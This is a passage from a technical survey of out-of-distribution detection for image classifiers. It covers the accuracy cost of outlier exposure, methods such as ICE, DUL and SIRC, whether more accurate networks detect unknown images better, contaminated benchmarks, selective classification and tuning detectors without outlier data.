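Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 10% are OOD. If its accuracy drops by 2.79 points, as Generalized ODIN's does on CIFAR-100, it labels 251 fewer of the 9,000 ID images correctly. If a missed outlier is exactly as harmful as a wrong label, the method has to catch at least 251 more of the 1,000 outliers to be worth using. With LogitNorm's drop of 0.91 points, it has to catch at least 82 more. If only 1% of the images are OOD, Generalized ODIN loses 276 correct labels, and there are only 100 outliers to catch. No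 detector could make up for that loss unless missed outliers were more harmful than wrong labels.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of OOD images, $t$ the tax, $g$ the increase in the share of outliers caught, and $r$ the harm of a missed outlier relative to a wrong label. The method is worth its tax if

$$r\,\pi\, g > (1-\pi)\,t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r > \frac{(1-\pi)\,t}{\pi\, g}$$

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the OpenOOD team, measured the effect of OE in *The Best of Both Worlds*. An ordinary CIFAR-100 network was 80.99% accurate. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, its MSP missed 74.6% of OOD images from six datasets, mostly textures, scenes and house numbers. After training with OE, accuracy was 80.15% and the miss rate was 26.9%. At these rates, OE loses 76 correct labels and catches 477 more outliers in the example with 1,000 outliers.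 It is therefore worth using if a missed outlier is at least 0.16 times as harmful as a wrong label. If only one image in 1,000 is OOD, a missed outlier has to be nearly 18 times as harmful.

The comparison with the MSP overstates OE's advantage. Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary network missed 61.5% of the outliers without reducing accuracy. Compared with that, OE caught 346 more outliers but classified 76 fewer images correctly. However, the detector may flag some of the newly mislabelled images, and those mistakes would do less harm because the system would not act on them.

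### Why training on outliers can hurt

The classification loss and the outlier loss act on the same weights, so reducing one can increase the other. *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues) attributes the accuracy lost under outlier exposure (OE) to three causes.

They call one of them "contradictory gradient". On a known image, ordinary training raises only the logit of the true class and lowers all the others. OE asks for equal probabilities on an outlier, and the derivative of its loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

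$$p_c - \frac{1}{K}$$

Training lowers a logit when this derivative is positive and raises it when it is negative. For the apple with an 85% probability of frog, the derivative is 0.75 for frog, −0.07 for bird and −0.08 for each of the other eight classes. One training step therefore lowers the frog logit but raises the logits of the other nine classes, though the apple belongs to none of them. A loss that raises the energy of outliers avoids this because it lowers every logit. But it is usually combined with a term that lowers the energy of known images, and that term raises the logits of wrong classes as well as the right one.

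The second cause, "false likelihood", is that an image can have a high logit for a class without being typical of it. Suppose a network has one feature, the dog logit equals that feature, and dog images cluster around 3. A dog at 2 has a logit of 2 and an outlier at 8 has a logit of 8, so a loss that relies on logits treats the outlier as a better example of a dog, even though it is five times as far from the centre of the cluster.

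The third cause is a shift in the features. OE moves outliers towards the space between the classes, and some may pass through a known class on the way. The last layer then has to give a confident prediction for a dog and an uncertain one for an outlier with almost the same features. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with two-dimensional points that training could move freely.

Their remedy, ICE (in-distribution compatible outlier exposure), replaces the last linear layer with a centre for each class and a shared covariance matrix, which the network learns along with its other weights. The score $s_c$ is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from the features to the centre of class $c$. On a known image, an added loss of $-s_y$ pulls the features towards the centre of the true class. On an outlier, the loss is

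$$-\log\left(1-e^{\max_c s_c}\right)$$

which pushes the outlier away from the nearest class and ignores the rest. At a squared distance of 0.5 from that class, the loss is 0.93. At 3 it is 0.05, so outliers that are already far away have little effect on training.

Wu and colleagues tested ICE with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and a WideResNet that reached 95.11% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training:

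| Outlier loss | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 95.23% | 94.88% |
| Energy | 95.88% | 94.13% |
| ICE | 96.02% | 96.38% |

Fine-tuning for ten epochs with a small learning rate avoids the accuracy loss even with OE, but OE detected outliers slightly better when the network was trained on them from the start. On CIFAR-100, ICE raised accuracy from 76.01% to 77.74%, while OE lowered it to 75.82%. The two methods detected outliers about equally well, with ICE slightly better on AUROC (90.9% against 90.5%) but worse on FPR95 (35.0% against 31.8%).

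Another test suggests that the contradictory gradient causes most of the accuracy loss. Wu and colleagues kept the ordinary last layer but trained it to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, which removes the contradiction but not the other two problems. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.81%, compared with 94.13% for the energy loss, so this change alone achieved about three quarters of ICE's improvement over the energy loss. The Gaussian layer with the energy loss reached only 93.95%.

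ICE can't be used without collected outliers. The causes may still matter for synthetic outliers, because ASCOOD penalises confident predictions on its damaged images much as OE does, which creates the same kind of gradient.

### The sensitive-robust dilemma

A test on ordinary ID images can miss some of the lost accuracy. Zhang, Feng and colleagues added noise to images of known classes and found that networks trained on outliers classified them much less accurately. A detector should be sensitive to new classes, but the classifier should stay robust when a known class looks a little different. They call this conflict the sensitive-robust dilemma.

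Their argument is that a network cannot easily be unsure about one kind of strange image and sure about another. The theorem behind it gives a lower limit on the cross-entropy loss for altered images of known classes:

$$\text{loss on altered images} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{OE}}-\log K\right]^{1/2} - 2d$$

$L_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier term of OE, measured on images of new classes. Its minimum is $\log K$, so better training on this objective shrinks the middle term and raises the limit. $d$ measures how differently the possible networks can behave on altered images and on images of new classes. If the two are alike to the network, $d$ is small, and the uncertainty it learns for new classes spreads to altered images. $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the set of possible networks.

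If $d$ is large, the limit falls below zero and rules out nothing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues expect $d$ to be limited because new classes are so diverse that some of them must resemble altered images of known ones. That seems right for some new classes, but perhaps not for the average one. The theorem also concerns cross-entropy rather than accuracy. A network that assigns 19% to "dog" and 9% to each of nine other classes has a loss of 1.66 on a noisy image of a dog, but still labels it correctly. The theorem therefore explains why confidence on altered images might fall, but only an experiment can show whether accuracy falls too.

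In the experiments, better detection often came with lower classification accuracy. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and on images with Gaussian noise, along with the share of OOD images that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images. The CIFAR networks used OpenOOD's outliers. DUL is the remedy that Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose.

| Known images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise | OOD images accepted |
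|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.1% | 87.9% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, MSP | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 80.2% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 80.9% | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary, MSP | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | OE | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
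| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-100, OE lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on ordinary images and by almost ten on noisy ones. If all 9,000 ID images in the earlier example were noisy, OE would reduce the number of correct labels by 873 instead of 76. The loss on noisy images agrees with Li and colleagues' result for OE. On ImageNet-200, accuracy on noisy images barely changed, but OE also improved detection much less, so the result does not show that OE can greatly improve detection on bigger images without lowering accuracy.

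The size of the loss depends on how strongly the training emphasises outliers. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of the outlier term:

| Weight in OE | Error on noisy images | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

A weight of 0.0005, a thousandth of Hendrycks and colleagues' usual one, gives about 90% of the improvement in detection with less than half of the extra classification error. With the energy loss, a weight of 0.0001 cut the share of OOD images accepted from 20.6% to 14.7% without raising the classification error. Lowering the weight is therefore a simple way to avoid much, but not all, of the conflict between detection and accuracy.

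DUL, short for "decoupled uncertainty learning", tries to remove the conflict by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Like MoDEX, it predicts a Dirichlet distribution, whose average is the prediction and whose spread serves as the detection score. DUL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on three terms:

- the ordinary classification loss on known images
- a penalty on each outlier whose spread has not grown by a set margin since fine-tuning began
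- a penalty for changing the average class probabilities on outliers

With DUL, an outlier that the classifier gave a 90% probability of being a frog should keep that probability, but with a wider spread around it. The classifier isn't trained to make less confident predictions on outliers, so there is no lowered confidence to carry over to noisy images of frogs. In the table, DUL detects outliers better than OE on all three datasets, and its accuracy on noisy images matches or slightly exceeds the ordinary network's.

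Zhang, Feng and colleagues also added the last penalty to existing methods. With the energy loss, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose from 79.0% to 87.5%, while the share of OOD images accepted rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. With OE, accuracy recovered similarly, but the share accepted rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. One would expect this if OE's equal probabilities cause the conflict, because a network cannot both assign equal probabilities to outliers and keep its original predictions on them.

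Zhang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DUL also needs collected outliers. They say the theorem applies to any MSP-based detector, however it is trained, but all the networks that lost accuracy in their tests had trained on real outliers. These results leave open whether LogitNorm or IsoMax makes a classifier more fragile under noise.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Even if training for detection can harm accuracy, training for accuracy might help detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a small convolutional network with three open set methods on the field's standard benchmarks, including digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

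That figure mixes easy and hard datasets. Handwritten digits are easier than Tiny ImageNet photographs both to classify and to distinguish from unknown classes, so accuracy and detection would correlate somewhat even if better training had no effect on detection. The paper's ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by using the same known classes throughout. Across networks of several architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

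Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With unlimited data, the usual loss produces a calibrated classifier, so a network with fewer errors should also have more reliable confidence. But calibration only concerns images that belong to one of the known classes. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and still give high confidence to the label "frog" for a picture of an apple, because CIFAR-10 has no apple class.

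They also used this correlation to improve detection. They raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy with longer training, stronger augmentation and other standard methods, and replaced the MSP with the maximum logit. The resulting classifier beat the previous best results on four of six open set benchmarks.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found a positive correlation between accuracy and detection performance across 525 published ImageNet classifiers, mainly using the MSP. They built a separate test for each network. For every candidate class from the larger ImageNet-21K, they averaged the network's confidence over 150 images, then sorted the classes by that average and formed groups of 1,000 classes, from easy to hard. They tested detection on a further 50 images per class. On the hardest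 group, every network's detection was close to chance, however accurate the network was. For example, all 525 networks labelled more than half of the images of one hard class, the viceroy butterfly, as the monarch it mimics.

Both studies compared many architectures and mostly used detection scores computed from the network's output. Larger networks may classify and detect better because they learn richer features, so other ways of raising accuracy may not improve detection.

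### How mistakes on known images create a correlation

Part of the correlation is a matter of arithmetic. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers, most of them on data with wrong labels, and tested 20 post-hoc scores on each. They measured AUROC separately for known images that the network classified correctly and for those it got wrong. If $a$ is the accuracy, the overall figure is a weighted average:

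$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a score separates correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90%, but separates misclassified images from OOD images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%. The overall AUROC is then 80% if the network's accuracy is 75%, and 88% if its accuracy is 95%. The 8-point gain comes entirely from the higher classification accuracy, because the AUROC for each group of images is unchanged.

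The MSP is close to this example. Its median AUROC between misclassified known images and OOD images was about 50%, and it did not rise with accuracy. Of the 20 scores, the MSP also had the strongest correlation between classification accuracy and OOD detection performance. The correlation was generally weaker for scores that use earlier layers, such as GRAM. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that many OOD detectors are partly failure detectors, so they look better when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

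### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, to separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Some had ordinary training, and others had strong augmentation, contrastive learning, newer training recipes or adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered images. The paper tested 21 post-hoc scores on each network. The eight OOD test sets were made up of OpenOOD's near and far groups, an "extreme" group with digits and pictures of clothing, and a group of synthetic images.

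Detection first improved as accuracy rose, then declined slightly. The turning point was 76.19%, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 for networks up to 76.19% accuracy, −0.08 for those above it, and 0.04 for all 56 networks together.

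A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, even if the large number of measurements makes it statistically significant. There is good evidence that extra accuracy stops improving detection, but not that it usually harms it. The rising part of the trend also depends heavily on the adversarially trained networks, which make up most of the low-accuracy group. These networks may detect poorly for reasons other than their accuracy, such as smaller gaps between their logits.

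The averages don't show how much the scores differed. Detection rose steeply with the MSP and GEN and modestly with KNN. Once accuracy exceeded that of the ordinary network, detection fell sharply with SCALE and ReAct but hardly changed with GEN and GRAM. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to strong regularisation. For instance, training recipes that blend images and their labels compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so known and unknown images overlap more. These recipes also change the feature values that ReAct and SCALE use.

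The team also split the results by whether the network classified the known image correctly. These are AUROCs for three scores:

| Score | Correct vs. misclassified known images | Correct known images vs. OOD | Misclassified known images vs. OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

On correctly classified images, the MSP, KNN and GRAM have nearly equal AUROCs. The MSP's overall AUROC is lower because it scores misclassified images as if they were unknown, while GRAM treats correctly and incorrectly classified images alike. By the formula above, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would add about 0.9 points to the MSP's overall AUROC, 0.2 to KNN's and nothing to GRAM's, if the other figures stayed the same.

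This mixing effect cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they looked separately at correctly classified and misclassified images. Training must therefore also change how the network responds to unknown images.

### Matching the score to the training

In an analysis of variance from the study of 56 networks, the kind of OOD image accounted for 34.2% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and score accounted for 21.1%, far more than either the network or the score did alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out near-OOD images, which all the scores detect poorly, the combination's share rose to 33.4%. How well a score works therefore depends largely on the network it is used with.

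SCALE nevertheless had the best average rank across the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, followed by GRAM at 6.54. NNGuide, ASH and fDBD also did well, while the MSP and temperature scaling ranked low. SCALE, ASH and ReAct were at or near their best on the ordinary ResNet-50, where researchers usually develop such scores. GRAM and fDBD lost only about 2 points on average when the training changed.

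GRAM's high rank may not hold on other test images. Krumpl and colleagues included digits, clothing and synthetic images, which differ from photographs in fine texture as well as content, and GRAM's use of early layers probably helps it detect them. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, with an ordinary ResNet-50, GRAM's AUROC was 61.7% on near-OOD images and 79.7% on far-OOD images, well below the MSP's on both. GRAM may therefore rank lower for a user who expects new kinds of animal.

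For networks with ordinary training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the detection scores that lead the benchmarks. For heavily regularised networks, they suggest KNN, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance, or comparing scores afresh on the network in question. They studied only ResNet-50s in detail, although a smaller test on vision transformers supported their main findings. Vaze and colleagues' near-perfect correlation among ResNets is compatible with these findings. Networks in one family can gain accuracy from greater depth, whereas Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ResNet-50s were all the same size, so the source of the extra accuracy seems to matter more than the amount.

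## Do benchmark scores measure what a deployed classifier needs?

Almost every comparison so far uses images that somebody has sorted into known and unknown, and most summarise a detector's performance with a single AUROC. People who deploy a classifier have to choose a threshold before their images arrive, and nobody has sorted those images for them. A wrong label also does harm whether the object was new or just hard to recognise. A detector that leads a benchmark may be less useful in deployment than its rank suggests. One reason is that some benchmark images are in the wrong group.

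### Known objects among the "unknown" images

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each dataset that researchers commonly use as unknown images for ImageNet-1K. They looked for any of the 1,000 known classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

| Dataset | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
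| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Test set by Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a known class. For example, the benchmark that includes SSB-hard treats rainbow lorikeets as unknown, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet-1K class. Other images contain a known object alongside the labeled one, such as a plate next to a table knife.

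SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet. Imagine a detector that recognises every truly unknown image and treats the contaminated 41.6% like any other known image. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would be

$$0.584 \times 100\% + 0.416 \times 50\% = 79.2\%$$

SCALE's AUROC of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 is close to this limit. If SCALE scored the contaminated images like other images of known objects, it would need an AUROC of about 97% on the truly unknown ones to reach 77.4% overall, which is hard to believe. More likely, it flags many images of known objects as unknown, and the benchmark counts these mistakes as successes. OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has 980 categories instead of 1,000, so the limit may differ slightly.

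Contamination can also penalise a better network. In a photograph of a flying fox, an animal outside the known classes, a ViT recognised the oranges in the background with enough confidence that its detector accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the same image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image, which counted as correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and measured the effect, using a ViT and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. The share of Species images accepted as known fell by 25.6 percentage points with the MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and made the difference between them look smaller.

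They then built NINCO from images in 64 classes, which they had checked one by one. Their best detector, Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. Someone who expects one kind of unknown object could therefore get far worse results than the average suggests.

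Another test used simple synthetic images, including some that a broken or covered camera might produce. On a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none.

### New classes or a new kind of picture?

Even a clean test set can give misleading scores if its images come from a different source than the known ones, because a detector may respond to the style of the pictures instead of the objects in them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reduced this difference by taking their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, which also contains the known classes of ImageNet-1K. They removed every class above or below a known class in ImageNet's hierarchy, then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. The dataset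 has 31,807 images.

The table gives average AUROCs for 13 convolutional networks. The last column also counts misclassified known images as ones to flag.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
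| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

ASH-B beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but that advantage disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the tested scores beats the MSP by more than 0.9 points. The MSP is the best of these scores at failure detection.

Yang and colleagues compared how the maximum logit and the MSP rank each group of images, to find out how the maximum logit can beat the MSP at one task and lose at the other. The two scores ranked the unknown images almost identically. The maximum logit gained its 0.7 points by ranking misclassified known images as more familiar than the MSP did, as Krumpl and colleagues' split by correct and incorrect predictions would suggest. This raises the score on a new-class benchmark because those images do belong to known classes, but a user who wants to catch wrong labels would want them ranked as less familiar.

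The newer scores were also more sensitive to changes that don't affect an image's class. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. But ViM, which had ranked the original photograph as more familiar than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them. The researchers also applied the scores to networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than any other. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, so part of their response doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

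ImageNet-OOD contains no animals or plants. Yang and colleagues removed all organisms because ImageNet's hierarchy handles them inconsistently (for instance, it doesn't list "herbivore" above "cattle"). Their results therefore apply to new kinds of object but don't establish how well the scores recognise a new species.

### Rejecting wrong labels and unknown images together

Selective classification lets a classifier refuse to answer and aims for few errors among the answers it gives. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) added out-of-distribution (OOD) images to this task. An accepted image has a penalty of 0 if its label is correct, $\beta$ if it is a misclassified in-distribution image and $1-\beta$ if it is OOD. The selective risk is the average penalty over the accepted images. If a system accepts 800 images,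 of which 700 have correct labels, 60 have wrong labels and 40 are OOD, the risk with $\beta=0.5$ is (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.5) / 800, or 6.25%.

The detector now has to separate correctly classified images from everything else. The table gives results for ResNet-50s trained on 200 ImageNet classes, averaged over five networks and nine OOD datasets. The threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified images.

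| Score | AUROC, misclassified images | AUROC, OOD images | Misclassified images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC | 90.1% | 93.4% | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Energy and ViM catch more unknown images than the MSP but let many more wrong labels through. SIRC, short for "softmax information retaining combination", is Xia and Bouganis's attempt to avoid this trade. It starts from a score that is good at finding mistakes, such as the MSP, and adds a feature score $s$ that is low for unusual images:

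$$C(x) = -\left(1-\text{MSP}(x)\right)\left(1+e^{-(s-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a=\mu-3\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ on known images, so the method needs no outliers. The lower $C$ is, the more suspicious the image. If $s$ is average, the second factor is 1.05 and SIRC behaves almost like the MSP. If $s$ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. An image with an MSP of 0.9 then scores −0.84, lower than the −0.42 of an image with an MSP of 0.6 and an average $s$. The version in the table uses entropy in place of the MSP and the residual from ViM as $s$.

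Because SIRC multiplies its two parts, it has trouble with an unknown image on which the network is almost certain. With an MSP of 0.999 and the same unusual features, $C$ is only −0.008. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the best possible rule adds the two parts instead. It rejects an image if

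$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\left(1-\max_c P_{\text{in}}(c\mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a known image and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an unknown one. With both costs at 0.2, an image with a top probability of 0.999 that is five times as likely under the unknown distribution has a left side of about 1.0, so the rule rejects it despite the confidence. The rule also rejects an image with a top probability of 0.6 and a density ratio of 0.1, because its left side is 0.26.

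Known images provide no information about $p_{\text{out}}$, which appears in the density ratio. The plug-in estimator for users without outliers therefore replaces the ratio with a quantity computed from an existing post-hoc score, and it uses the MSP in place of the true class probability. How well this works depends on the score. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the estimator on sets that were half OOD, and weighted a missed outlier three times as heavily as a wrong label. On CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the unknown data, the risk averaged over all rejection rates was 0.205 when the estimator used the residual as its score, compared with 0.258 for SIRC and 0.307 for the MSP. On ImageNet, the residual version was best on five of eight OOD datasets but worse than the MSP on the other three. When they used the size of the feature vector instead of the residual, the estimator was worse than the MSP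 on all eight.

### Two scores with two thresholds

A system can also keep the two scores separate. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, published in March 2026, accept a prediction only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass their own threshold. They measure the result with

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels accepted}}{\text{all images accepted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels accepted}}{\text{all ID images}}$$

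and combine the two in the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. If the 800 accepted images from the earlier example came from a test with 1,000 ID images, precision is 87.5%, recall is 70% and F1 is 77.8%. DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds can reach. A companion measure, DS-AURC, takes the lowest risk possible at each share of ID images accepted and averages it over all shares.

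Here are their F1 results for a ResNet-18 on OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark, using each OOD score alone and then together with the MSP:

| OOD score | Alone, near-OOD | Alone, far-OOD | With the MSP, near-OOD | With the MSP, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.4% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Energy | 66.6% | 57.4% | 67.4% | 57.8% |
| KNN | 67.1% | 57.5% | 67.7% | 58.3% |
| ViM | 59.9% | 55.1% | 67.5% | 58.9% |
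| GRAM | 53.2% | 46.1% | 67.4% | 59.2% |

On near-OOD images, no other score used alone beats the MSP, and adding a second score to the MSP raises F1 by at most 0.3 points. On far-OOD images, GRAM is the worst score in the table when used alone, but adding it to the MSP raises F1 by 2.1 points, more than adding any other score does. GRAM probably helps because it responds to things the MSP misses.

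On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, the gains in F1 were even smaller, but the results were more favourable when measured by DS-AURC. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the MSP lowered the average risk from 9.8% to 7.7% on far-OOD images and from 24.1% to 22.6% on near-OOD ones.

Two thresholds can never do worse than one by these measures, because setting either threshold low enough to accept everything leaves the other score in sole charge. The measures also pick the best thresholds on the test images themselves, which nobody can do in practice. Li and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test, in which they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data and then tested on MNIST digits:

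| Scores | F1, thresholds from CIFAR-10 | F1, best thresholds for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The second score still improved results by 1.1 to 1.6 points. But choosing the thresholds with the wrong kind of unknown image lowered the two-score system's results by 5.9 points.

Changing the training helped more than adding a score. The SURE+ recipe combines two ways of mixing training images with an optimiser and weight averaging that make training more stable. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%, and the F1 of the MSP alone from 67.4% to 70.7% on near-OOD images and from 57.0% to 61.4% on far-OOD images. The joint measures can also reverse a ranking based on AUROC. A network trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another, was better than an ordinary network at detecting MNIST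 digits and slightly more accurate. But its confidence was less useful for identifying its own mistakes, and it did worse than the ordinary network on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

### False alarms when unknown images are rare

AUROC doesn't account for the proportion of images that are unknown, which affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose SIRC, with the ResNet-50 results above, screens 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. Its AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified ones is 93.4%, and the networks misclassify 19% of known images.

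| Group | Images | Share flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, correctly classified | 8,018 | 5% | 401 |
| Known, misclassified | 1,882 | 46% | 866 |
| OOD | 100 | 70% | 70 |

The detector raises 1,337 alarms, and only 70 of them, about 5%, concern an unknown image. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD images, $t$ the share of them that the detector flags and $f$ the share of ID images it flags, then

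$$\text{share of alarms that are OOD} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $t$ is 0.70 and $f$ is 0.128. In a test set that is half OOD, about 85% of the images the same detector flags would be OOD. For half of the flagged images to be OOD when only 1% of all images are, it would have to flag no more than 0.7% of the known images while still catching 70% of the unknown ones.

Whether these are false alarms depends on what the user wants. A biologist looking for new species would have to go through 19 flagged images to find one unknown. The flags would be much more useful to someone who only wants to avoid wrong labels, because the classifier would have mislabeled 936 of the 1,337 flagged images, or 70%.

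### How much outlier data is still involved?

A method that uses no outliers in training can still depend on them for tuning. OpenOOD tunes its detectors on OOD validation images, as Li and colleagues did in their comparison, but a user without outlier images can't do this.

Several researchers have tuned detectors on substitutes for real out-of-distribution (OOD) images. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) describes tuning ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on random noise, on blends of two known images, and on known images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. Macêdo and colleagues used adversarial images to tune the methods they compared with IsoMax. Researchers who use such substitutes have to decide how strong the alterations should be. According to *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), nobody had formally treated the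 problem of tuning without real OOD images or systematically compared these substitutes.

The evidence on how much tuning matters is patchy. In one case, Lee and colleagues' detector caught less than half as many SVHN images when they tuned it on adversarial images instead of outliers, whereas ReAct did well with an activation cap chosen on random noise. The MSP, the maximum logit and energy at its recommended temperature have no settings to tune. Xia and Bouganis point out that a labelled set of known images is enough to set a threshold that accepts a fixed share of correctly classified images. Balancing missed outliers against false alarms is harder, because it requires some idea of how common the unknown images are and what they look like.

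Pre-training can also expose a network to the test classes, though less visibly. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pre-trained on that collection may already have learned the supposedly unknown classes from labelled images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such pre-training greatly improved feature-based detectors, even on NINCO, which takes only one of its 64 classes directly from ImageNet-21K. The improvement did not differ substantially between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K classes, whatever the source of their images, and those that don't. This suggests that the network benefited from learning more varied features and not mainly from having seen the test classes before.

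That is one test on one dataset, and the pre-training results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* suggest that leakage may matter more elsewhere. More data doesn't guarantee better detection either. The networks pre-trained with CLIP and later fine-tuned were among the most accurate in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study but detected NINCO images surprisingly poorly.

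"Without outlier data" usually means only that the training loss used no images labelled as outliers. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K can fit that description even if its score was tuned on OOD validation images. A much stricter standard would also rule out outlier data in pre-training and tuning. A CIFAR-10 network meets that standard if it is trained from scratch, uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its score, and has its threshold set on known images.

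### Medical images and apple leaves

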